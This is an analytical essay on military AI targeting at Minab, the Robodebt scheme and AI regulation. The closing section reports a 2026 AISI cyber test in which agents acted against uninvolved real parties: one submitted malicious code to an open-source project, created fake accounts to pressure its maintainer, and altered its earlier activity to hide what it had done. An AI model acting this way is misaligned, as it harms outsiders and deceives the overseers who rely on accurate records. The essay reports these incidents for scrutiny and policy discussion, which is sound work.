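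The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and a naval base was still nearby. Separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, according to a Washington Post analysis of satellite images carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017, and a 2018 image showed brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch.

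At least one American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019 in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes Los Angeles Times reporting. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, which still listed it as part of a naval facility.

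That database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. An ordinary web search might have raised doubts about Minab, since Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

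The military calls a fixed site chosen in advance a deliberate target. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains how such a target is normally reviewed before it goes to a pilot or a missile crew. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of targets built up over decades, and military lawyers examine it. Reviewers look at each target again in the last day or two before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for a pixel-by-pixel software comparison of new and old satellite images. Commanders can also order "target vetting", an optional check on the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Officials have not said whether anyone requested either check at Minab.

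Cohen reports for CNN, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two unnamed sources attributed this to "expediency", saying the commanders were rushing to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the alerts were part of the platform the Pentagon used to develop targets. If these sources are right, senior officers knew that records like the school's needed checking and decided not to wait, so an old clerical error does not fully explain the strike.

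### Maven and Claude

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other information into one picture of the battlefield. It also identifies the friendly unit best placed to attack a target and proposes how to attack, including the direction and munitions. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described these functions at a Palantir conference on March 12, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. According to Albergotti, Maven can also suggest targets and help rank them, and it cuts planning from hours or days to minutes. It is therefore a decision-support system, like the Gospel and Lavender.

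Claude is one component of Maven, and accounts differ on what it did in Iran. Albergotti says Claude quickly scans and summarizes documents. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. The Decoder, however, says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

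The first two descriptions could both be true, because an officer may treat a building that a summary mentions as a point of interest. The third is harder to reconcile with them. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, so The Decoder's figure may come from someone confusing the number of targets hit with the number Claude proposed. Amnesty International USA cites an interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran.

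None of these accounts shows that Claude chose the school. The military had classified the site as a naval facility before the analyst's 2019 note, and Anthropic did not exist until 2021. Maven's role is less clear. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. That is compatible with the target coming from a decades-old list, since Maven could have taken the site from the old database and suggested it to planners for that day's strikes.

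### Kevin Baker and charismatic technology

In March, Kevin Baker argued in the *Guardian* that asking whether Claude had selected the school obscured a more serious problem, the military's effort to collapse the "kill chain". His article, quoted in Longreads (2026), defines this as "the steps between detecting something and destroying it". People chose to speed up this process in order to remove people from it, which in Baker's view left ample room for a mistake like Minab.

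Baker draws on the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, whose 1987 book *Plans and Situated Actions* examined how formal procedures hide the work that produces their results. The file on the school described it as a military facility, and Baker argues that such plans look complete afterward because of what they filter out. For example, the analyst's note shows that someone in the organization knew about the changes at the site, but the planners' file did not mention them.

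He took the idea of a charismatic technology from Morgan Ames, who studied One Laptop per Child, a project to give cheap laptops to children in poor countries. In *The Charisma Machine* (2019), Ames adapted the sociologist Max Weber's concept of charismatic authority, in which followers obey a leader because they believe he or she has exceptional powers. Supporters expected the laptop to transform education because of its promise. They gave much less thought to teachers, repairs and places to charge it, which largely determined whether children got any use out of it.

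Claude's charisma, if that is the right word, attracted blame as well as admiration. People who think a chatbot chose the school and people who think one will win the war may both be crediting it with work that analysts, databases and older software do. Baker was right that people were blaming Claude without evidence, but the dates do not support very well his belief that the argument about Claude was keeping people from examining the faster targeting process.

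### What reporters examined in March

On March 8, eight days after the strike, a Philadelphia Inquirer columnist complained in *AI error or not, Iran school bombing is a permanent stain* (2026) that debate about AI was hiding human responsibility. By March 11, The Daily Beast had relayed a Politico report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's staff cuts had severely limited the offices that oversee civilian harm. That day, the New York Times reported that officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause and suspected human error. NPR reported, in a story carried by Michigan Public (2026), that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and that a formal investigation had begun.

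By March 12, ProPublica had published a long article on how Trump officials had sidelined a plan for avoiding civilian deaths, which left attack plans with limited scrutiny. All this came before Baker's *Guardian* article. Albergotti's March 18 report was even more direct, placing the blame on the people who build target lists rather than on AI.

Baker could reply that most of these reporters were writing about missing safeguards, while he was writing about the drive for speed that made safeguards inconvenient. The distinction is fair, but it makes his complaint much narrower. Journalists had started examining the institution within two weeks, while the argument about Claude was at its height. If nobody had mentioned Claude, they might have started sooner, though by eleven days at most, or written more. A count of articles on each subject would be better evidence than a handful of dates.

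In the second week of March, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth to ask how far the military had used AI in the strikes, how it was limiting civilian casualties, and whether it would investigate the attack on the school as a war crime. Attention to AI may have added to this scrutiny of the military without causing it, since the deaths of so many children would probably have prompted a letter anyway.

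### Cuts to civilian protection

The plan ProPublica described dated from August 2022, when the Defense Department under President Biden published 133 actions to reduce civilian harm and respond to it better. They included a system for recording incidents, training to counter cognitive bias, and "red teams" that challenge a plan's assumptions to help prevent mistaken target identification. The department also created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to give regional commands expertise. Congress required the center by law, and another law requires the department to have a policy on civilian casualties.

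The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Defense Department's internal watchdog, published an evaluation of this program on May 13. By February 2025 the department had mostly met seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly met the other four. That month the acting head of policy and the secretary of the Army each proposed eliminating the center or cutting it sharply. In May 2025 the department asked Congress to repeal the law that required the center.

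Hegseth had still not announced a decision in April 2026, but much of the department had long since cut back its work on the program. The program's steering committee stopped meeting, and the Army stopped paying for the incident system and the red-team instructors. One regional command had largely cut its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025. The department had not fully met any of the plan's 11 objectives by the deadline at the end of September 2025.

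The main center went from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, and The Intercept (2026) reported that it still had nine in July 2026. Erfan, summarizing Bloomberg, says that Central Command's own team shrank from ten people to one and that no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

The evidence does not show that the cuts caused the deaths. The error at Minab had gone uncorrected for years, including about two and a half years when the program was growing. The inspector general also found serious problems before the cuts. Hiring was slow, and the steering committee did not say which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024. A full team at Central Command would have had a better chance of noticing a school with a soccer pitch, but nobody can say whether it would have looked at that site among more than a thousand.

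Officials on the Joint Staff and in the regional commands told the inspector general that losing the money and staff increases the risk of civilian casualties and failed strikes. Their warning was about military operations in general, so it makes the cuts a plausible contributor to what happened at Minab but doesn't show that they were decisive.

The evaluation is also only modest evidence about the argument over AI. The inspector general's staff were collecting evidence by February 2025, a year before the strike, so neither the children's deaths nor Claude prompted their work. But the argument over Claude didn't stop them from publishing it either. The inspector general concluded that the department might not be complying with its own legally required policy, and asked for a plan to ensure that it did. Discouragingly, the under secretary for policy did not agree that such a plan was necessary.

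### AI's part in the strike

In September, Bloomberg published an account of the Pentagon's unreleased investigation, citing officials involved in the investigation. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarizes the findings as outdated intelligence, misclassification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Erfan's summary adds the staff cuts.

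The pace helps explain the reliance on AI. More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours is at least one every 86 seconds. Staff had far less time to finalize targets than in earlier wars, and they used Maven to do in minutes what had once taken people hours. Some at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it didn't.

Both this account and CNN's report that commanders ignored warnings could be accurate, though they seem to conflict. Software can use a date to identify a record that is overdue for review, but noticing that a supposed naval building has a playground requires comparing the record with recent images. Commanders may have dismissed alerts about overdue records while their staff assumed that Maven was checking the records against images.

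Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added features to Maven to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag errors that human reviewers had missed. This suggests that such a check was possible and that Palantir thought it worth adding, though it is not an admission of fault.

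Albergotti had argued in March that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in more information than human analysts. That overestimated the software in use. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The figures are old, and recognizing a truck is a different task from noticing that a compound has changed. But people relied on Maven on February 28, and the school was still on the target list.

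The attribution test gives different results for Claude and Maven. Without Claude, the database would have been just as wrong and would still have included the site. Without Maven, staff might not have been able to prepare so many targets in a day. They might have checked Minab properly or left it for later, though they could also have worked through the same list and hit the school anyway. Heeding the warnings and re-verifying the site before approving it would have been a more reliable safeguard than removing either system, because commanders would very probably have found the school.

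The people who blamed Claude in March were largely wrong. The September account does not vindicate them, because its finding about AI concerns how staff used Maven. The two claims are easy to confuse because "AI" can refer to either Claude or Maven. Erfan's headline says the Pentagon blames AI for the strike, but the article lists AI as one of three failures and says staff were relying on it under time pressure.

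Baker's argument is stronger on this point than on press coverage, because overreliance on Maven followed from a decision to attack very fast with few people checking. But his argument also has to account for Maven itself, which made that pace practical, much as drones did for hundreds of strikes in Waziristan.

The military made similar mistakes before it used large language models. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike there that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Removing Claude from Maven would therefore leave this older problem unsolved.

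### The unpublished investigation

An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been struck, and that within a week the first two stages of a routine damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible. President Trump had at first blamed Iran.

Cohen's sources said that Central Command never ordered the third stage, in which analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, study all the relevant intelligence. They called the omission unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike. A US official told CNN that the formal investigation was meant to replace the third stage, but the sources suspected a political motive. Trump had claimed that US strikes a year earlier "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The Defense Intelligence Agency concluded that they had not, and its director later lost his job.

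A general from outside Central Command led the formal investigation and submitted a version of the findings in April, which Central Command then held. An unnamed US official told CNN that the delay occurred because the failures went back years and needed further study. Central Command's chief said on May 19 that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

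In July lawmakers publicly demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Some two dozen Democratic senators wrote that there was "no justification" for withholding an unclassified account. Central Command had closed off access to its interviews with the people involved, though the interviews might have helped officers still launching strikes on Iran avoid the same mistake. The Intercept reported that the nine people left at the civilian protection center were not allowed to investigate the attack.

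Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) says that by October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites Bloomberg's account that Hegseth's advisers had told staff it would stay unreleased until after November 3 at the earliest, though it had been nearly finished for months. The report was still unpublished on October 23, by which time the UN mission had found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

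The case fails the oversight test, because the argument over Claude does not explain any of these delays. The Pentagon opened an investigation during that argument, and its leaders then kept the results from the public. One attempt to deflect blame did involve AI, but not Maven or Claude. In July, Trump suggested without evidence that images of American missile fragments at the school might be "AI generated". He also told Fox News that he didn't think there could be a conclusive report.

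The choice of remedy could still displace oversight of the Pentagon later. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that they hoped to prevent such errors by connecting the databases and adding more AI, for example to check targets automatically against services like Google Maps. Soon after that article appeared, the Pentagon announced a new program of AI agents. An automatic check might well have saved the children at Minab, and opposing one would be foolish. But the Pentagon could also present a new system to Congress as its response to the strike without rehiring anyone.

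Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the newspaper that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said that targeting was a dying career field after two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

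## Rules for AI models and rules for those who use them

Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government demanded that hundreds of thousands of people repay welfare benefits, although many of them owed nothing. Like the Minab strike, Robodebt combined unreliable data with haste and too few human checks. But its central calculation could be done on a pocket calculator, so a search for dangerous software would have found nothing.

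### How Robodebt created debts

Australians on benefits declared their income every fortnight. The Department of Human Services compared these declarations with the yearly pay employers had reported to the tax office. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reprints the royal commission's account of what happened when the figures differed. The department told the person to explain the difference online. If the person did not reply or could not document their wages, the system divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights and recalculated the benefit.

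An example with invented figures shows what could go wrong. Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for each dollar the recipient earns above $200 that fortnight. Mia, a student, has no work for 13 fortnights. She correctly declares that she earned nothing and receives 13 × $600 = $7,800. She then finds a job that pays $1,600 a fortnight and stops claiming, so she owes the government nothing. She earns $20,800 in the other 13 fortnights of the year.

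Her employer reports that it paid her $20,800 that year, without saying when. The system spreads this evenly over 26 fortnights, so it treats her as having earned $800 in each, even when she had no work. On that income her benefit would have been $600 − 0.5 × ($800 − $200) = $300. The department therefore claims that it overpaid her by $300 in each of 13 fortnights, or $3,900 in total, and a 10% penalty brings her debt to $4,290.

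Averaging also implies that Mia was entitled to $300 in each fortnight when she had the job. She gets no credit for that money because she did not claim it at the time, so treating her income as steady only counts against her. Someone who really did earn the same amount every fortnight would have had no false debt. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness for the commission, explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the method works especially badly for students because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

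The department first planned to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, or about 289,000 a year. Staff had previously reviewed around 20,000 for each of those years. The government eventually repaid A$746 million to some 381,000 people, an average of about A$1,960 each, and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The scheme had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion by the time a court approved the latest class action settlement in June 2026, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

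### The warnings

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation", as LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* recounts. Four months later, a committee of ministers received a proposal that did not mention averaging and promised that the government would calculate overpayments as before. A pilot then suggested that 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably wrong. Managers went ahead and measured success by reviews completed and money saved.

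By early 2017 the scheme was a public scandal. A longtime employee told a journalist that staff had warned about incorrect debts. The minister, Alan Tudge, dictated a reply less than 15 minutes after hearing of this, but it did not address the warnings. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry, and the commission found that both departments deceived the Ombudsman's office. The Department of Social Services concealed its 2014 legal advice. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that a tribunal had repeatedly rejected averaging in individual cases. The scheme continued until the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019.

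Inspecting the software would not have prevented this, because the software divided correctly. The pilot revealed the problem, but it tested the whole scheme, including how many people would fail to send in old payslips. On the attribution test, the main cause was the decision to treat an average as proof of a debt. The department could have kept the software and had staff confirm people's wages before demanding money, as they often had before. Automation still mattered, because it let the department pursue far more people than its staff could have handled themselves.

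Robodebt counts against the view that oversight of institutions is weak mainly because people are worrying about machines. The scheme relied on simple division, which nobody feared would escape human control. Reporters, welfare groups and the Ombudsman all examined the department, yet the scheme lasted almost three more years. The commission blamed pressure to save money, dishonesty by officials and the failure of the bodies that should have stopped them.

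The commission's recommendations mostly followed that diagnosis. Of the 57 listed by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), only two are mainly about automated decisions. One is for a consistent legal framework, under which departments would publish their algorithms and business rules for experts to examine. The other is for a body to audit automated decisions. Most of the rest concern departments, their lawyers and their overseers. For example, the commission wanted budget proposals to include any legal advice on whether they needed new legislation, and it wanted department heads to have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. It also expected worse from future programs because of the "speed and scale at which AI can be deployed", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

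### Whether safety is a property of the model

Laws on AI can regulate the model, the company that develops it or the institution that uses it. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, gave the best-known argument against concentrating on the model. It is mainly about misuse, and has three premises:

1. Whether an output does harm usually depends on what somebody does with it.
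2. A person who intends harm can hide that intention from the model.
3. A model that lacks this information cannot reliably separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so it will help with some harmful requests, refuse many harmless ones, or both.

They conclude that defenses against misuse must be mainly outside the model. Their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a malicious link. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, so a model that has not seen the linked page could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Email scanners and lists of malicious sites can catch the attack because they examine the link.

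Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. They argue that the relevant information is already online, that the hard steps are obtaining materials and working with them in a laboratory, and that most questions a terrorist would ask are ordinary questions about biology. They think developers should still test their models, but that independent groups should lead the testing and use it as early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, so that others can prepare.

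They also allow exceptions, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. At first they put sexual images made without a person's consent in the same category. They then accepted a reader's correction that a model cannot determine whether the person consented, so it can refuse these images only by refusing all intimate images. They still called refusing them all a "worthwhile tradeoff".

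This concession weakens the general argument, because it means that a model can make useful safety decisions without knowing the context, provided that society can tolerate the refusal of some harmless requests. Refusing to write any emails would be absurd, but refusing most detailed questions about making a dangerous virus more contagious might inconvenience a few thousand scientists, and a developer could give them separate access. The third premise therefore shows only that a model's refusals will be imperfect.

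In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the context of use, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Since Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, the two sides mostly disagree about how many there are. The answer depends on details of each kind of misuse, such as how much the model adds to what people can already do and whether anyone downstream could stop the misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also applies less directly to a model that causes harm nobody asked for.

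### What tests of a model can show

A more recent paper makes a related argument about evidence. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behavior of a system in use as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model, S is the scaffolding around it, such as its instructions, tools and interface, and C is the context, including the users and the people who supervise them. If S or C can vary, knowing M is not enough to work out B.

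Their example is two medical services built on the same model. When a user asks about a drug interaction, one service passes the question straight to the model and returns its first answer. The other has the model ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The second service is more cautious, but testing the model alone could not reveal the difference.

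Vishwarupe and colleagues then examined what benchmarks measure. Two outside coders scored ten well-known benchmarks, plus one that tests AI judges, on eight features that matter in use. None of the eleven measured whether a model helps people check its answers, for instance by citing evidence or stating uncertainty. Neither did five more that the researchers examined later. Staff in the Minab case were relying on Maven to flag stale intelligence, so it can matter a great deal whether a system makes its weak points visible.

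They also ran an experiment with 180 transcripts, in which three leading models worked under four sets of instructions. Instructions to support checking raised one model to the top score on that feature but had no measurable effect on another model. So testing the scaffolding alone is not enough either. An institution that copies another's safeguards but uses a different model may not get the same protection.

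Under the equation, model tests can still help predict what happens in deployment, because they can provide some evidence that an ability is absent. If skilled testers cannot get a model to design a working weapon with the best tools available, ordinary users with worse tools probably cannot either. Tests are much weaker evidence that a hospital or an army will make sensible use of the abilities a model has. The benchmarks in the audit mostly measured the quality of answers and conversations, not dangerous abilities.

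### Compute thresholds

Legislators who regulate models need to decide which ones to cover, and many have chosen a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text the model learns from. The factor of six is the sum of roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four to calculate the adjustments. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. This is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ for its strictest duties on models but below California's threshold of 10²⁶.

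A developer can calculate this figure before training starts, and more compute has generally meant a more capable model. A threshold also spares small companies and most university researchers. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the amount needed halved every year, after about three years and four months a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using 10²⁵. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that policymakers converged on 10²⁶ "rather arbitrarily". Legislators have not explained why a model just above the line needs rules that one just below it does not.

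Regulators also can't tell from training compute how a model will be used. The same model might write poems for one customer and rank job applicants for another. Robodebt's averaging involved no training, so no compute threshold would have covered it.

### The European Union's two sets of rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for models and for uses. The European Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI systems by risk. The member states and the European Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

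The rules for general-purpose models bind developers, who must document each model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and summarize the training data, with some exemptions for open models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must also test it, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2, 2026.

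The high-risk rules depend mainly on what an AI system is for. They cover uses such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. The company that supplies a high-risk system must manage its risks and design it so that people can oversee it. The institution that uses the system must monitor how it works, keep its logs and assign trained people to supervise it. Public bodies and some companies must also assess how their use could affect people's fundamental rights before they start using the system.

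These are the closest thing in the Act to deployment-level rules, and lawmakers delayed them. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most high-risk duties were due to begin. It postponed the duties for the listed uses by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, by which time the model rules will have applied for 28 months. The rules for AI in regulated products will apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.

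Even without the delay, some critics think the Act requires too little of institutions. Terren (2025) argues in *Beyond Safe Models* that it checks whether users keep records and assign human oversight, but not whether an institution has the capacity and incentives to use a system responsibly. A multinational with lawyers and auditors falls into the same risk category as a small recruitment platform with neither. The amending law gives this complaint some support by describing the high-risk requirements as addressing "specific risks inherent to AI systems", such as bias and unpredictable behavior. But Terren overstates how much the Act focuses on the properties of models, because its list of high-risk uses is based on what people do with them.

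Robodebt supports Terren's point about incentives. The department had plenty of lawyers, but its leaders wanted savings more than accurate debts. However, a regulator would struggle to assess a department's motives in advance, and the department would have reason to hide them.

The EU Act might not have covered Robodebt. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that public authorities use to reclaim benefits, but its definition of AI is meant to exclude software that only follows rules written entirely by people, and Robodebt's averaging was such a rule. The Australian commission's proposals are better on this point because they apply to automated decisions whether or not the software counts as AI. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, so European armies could use software like Lavender or Maven without following its rules.

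The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also added a ban that divides responsibility between suppliers and users more carefully. Since December 2, 2026, suppliers may not sell AI systems intended to make sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. Nor may they sell systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. Users may not use any system to make these images, but they may use a poorly protected system for lawful purposes. The Omnibus says that systems intended to make intimate images should include a way to collect and demonstrate consent, which would supply the information that, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, the model lacks.

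### California, New York and proposals for Congress

In September 2025 California adopted SB 53, a law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI models. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not punish employees who raise concerns about such risks. They can be fined up to $1 million for a violation.

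New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, became similar to California's law after negotiations. The legislature had originally voted to bar developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law drops that ban and relies on published plans and incident reports. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office to oversee them. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

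Under both laws, the model determines who is regulated, but the rules mostly apply to the company. A police force or welfare department that uses a covered model has no duties under either law. California separately regulates some organizations that use AI. Its civil rights regulations on employers' use of automated hiring tools took effect on October 1, 2025, two days after the governor signed SB 53. The two measures came from different bodies and had long been in preparation, so neither is likely to have caused the other, but they show that one state could work on rules for both AI companies and organizations that use AI.

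Other reformers would decide whether rules apply by looking at the company instead of the model. In 2025 the policy writer Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed *entity-based regulation*, which would cover companies that spend very large amounts on AI research and development. A bank supervisor examines how a bank manages risk as a whole, without waiting for one loan to pass a threshold. Similarly, an AI regulator could examine a company's security, unreleased models and internal decisions, whatever the size of its latest training run.

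This approach would greatly improve scrutiny of developers' decisions, especially when a company uses its own models internally. But the "entity" is the developer, so the proposal would leave out the Pentagon and Australia's welfare department, which made the important decisions at Minab and in Robodebt.

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential federal bill that Anthropic had drafted and been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026). Anthropic's draft would not require the evaluators who test models to have a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. These provisions concern models and the people who develop or test them, not the institutions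 that use them.

The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite this provision because the wording was "not precise enough". The new wording could affect oversight of institutions that use AI more than anything else in the bill. If a federal law on frontier models canceled state rules on how employers or police use AI, it would directly weaken oversight of those institutions, and the case would pass the oversight test. The case would not pass if the law replaced only state laws on catastrophic risk, like SB 53.

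| Rule or proposal | What brings it into force | Whom it binds | Duties for other institutions that use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose rules | A general-purpose model, with more duties above 10²⁵ operations | Developer | None |
| EU high-risk rules | A listed use or a safety role in a product | Supplier and user | Supervision, monitoring and records, from December 2027 at the earliest |
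| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | A model above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties depending on revenue | Developer | None |
| Entity-based regulation | A company's spending on AI | Developer | None |
| Anthropic's draft bill | For blocking a model, an imminent catastrophic risk | Developer | None reported |

### Why the EU delayed its rules on high-risk uses

The European delay is a good case for the oversight test because lawmakers postponed rules on users while rules on models stayed in force. Displacement would produce this pattern, but attention to models may not have caused the delay.

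The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to late technical standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national enforcement authorities, which have little to do with models. They say keeping the original date risked raising costs too much. The standards matter because a company that follows them can presume it complies with the Act. Without them, it has to work out for itself what terms like adequate accuracy mean, and may guess wrong.

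In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards organizations to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. European Parliament Research reports that the organizations published one harmonized standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

Business pressure probably mattered too. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, publicly asked the Commission to pause the Act's main duties for two years. Philip Haynes, in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, connects the amendments to a political debate about balancing innovation and competitiveness with public protection. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that supporters presented the amendments as simplification and a defense of European competitiveness. She thinks the high-risk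 duties are excessive, and complains that the amendments were largely cosmetic and only delayed those duties.

Lawmakers also cited the burden on businesses, especially small ones, to justify a smaller change to the rules on users. The original Act required companies and public bodies to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. These organizations now only have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding.

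The companies' letter also asked for a pause in the rules on general-purpose models, but the Commission let those rules begin on schedule a few weeks later. Perhaps public concern about powerful models made those rules politically harder to delay. If so, attention to the artifact protected the model rules, but that does not mean it weakened the high-risk rules. Alternatively, the model rules may simply have been easier to start. Developers could rely on a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025, and the Commission enforces the rules itself. The high-risk rules needed many technical standards and authorities in 27 countries.

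The standards organizations were not too busy with frontier models either. They received their request seven months before negotiators agreed on the general-purpose rules, and by October 2026 the Commission still had not asked them for any standards on general-purpose models. It is more plausible that the Commission's own staff were too busy. They spent much of 2024 and 2025 organizing the code of practice, and could have spent some of that time on the guidance on high-risk systems, which was late. Internal staffing records or testimony might show such a trade-off, but it is not among the public reasons for the delay.

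This evidence does not show that concern about AI displaced oversight of the institutions that use it. Missing standards, unprepared governments and worries about cost are enough to explain the delay, and the argument that it did depends on a guess about how officials spent their time.

The high-risk duties could be delayed again. The Commission had wanted to tie their start to the readiness of standards and other support, but lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Unless lawmakers change the Act again, the duties will begin in December 2027 even if the standards are unfinished. In that case, companies would have the same argument for a postponement that worked in 2026.

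Suppliers also have a reason to sell systems before that date. If at least one unit of a system is lawfully on the market by then, the supplier can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The original Act set a final deadline of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities, so this exemption matters most for private users such as employers. An employer could start using an old hiring tool on far more applicants, or stop reviewing its rejections, without changing the tool's design.

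## AI systems that act on their own during tests and internal use

An AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with software tools, can pick a target nobody gave it, whereas a rifle's owner chooses where to aim and managers decided whom Robodebt's software would pursue. Agents are therefore the hardest case for critics who want less attention on artifacts. If an agent harms someone its operators had never heard of, studying the agent doesn't obviously distract from studying the operators.

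### The July 2026 test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well models could break into computer networks. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organizations that had nothing to do with the test. Nine of the ten involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

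In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. When somebody challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But AISI acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

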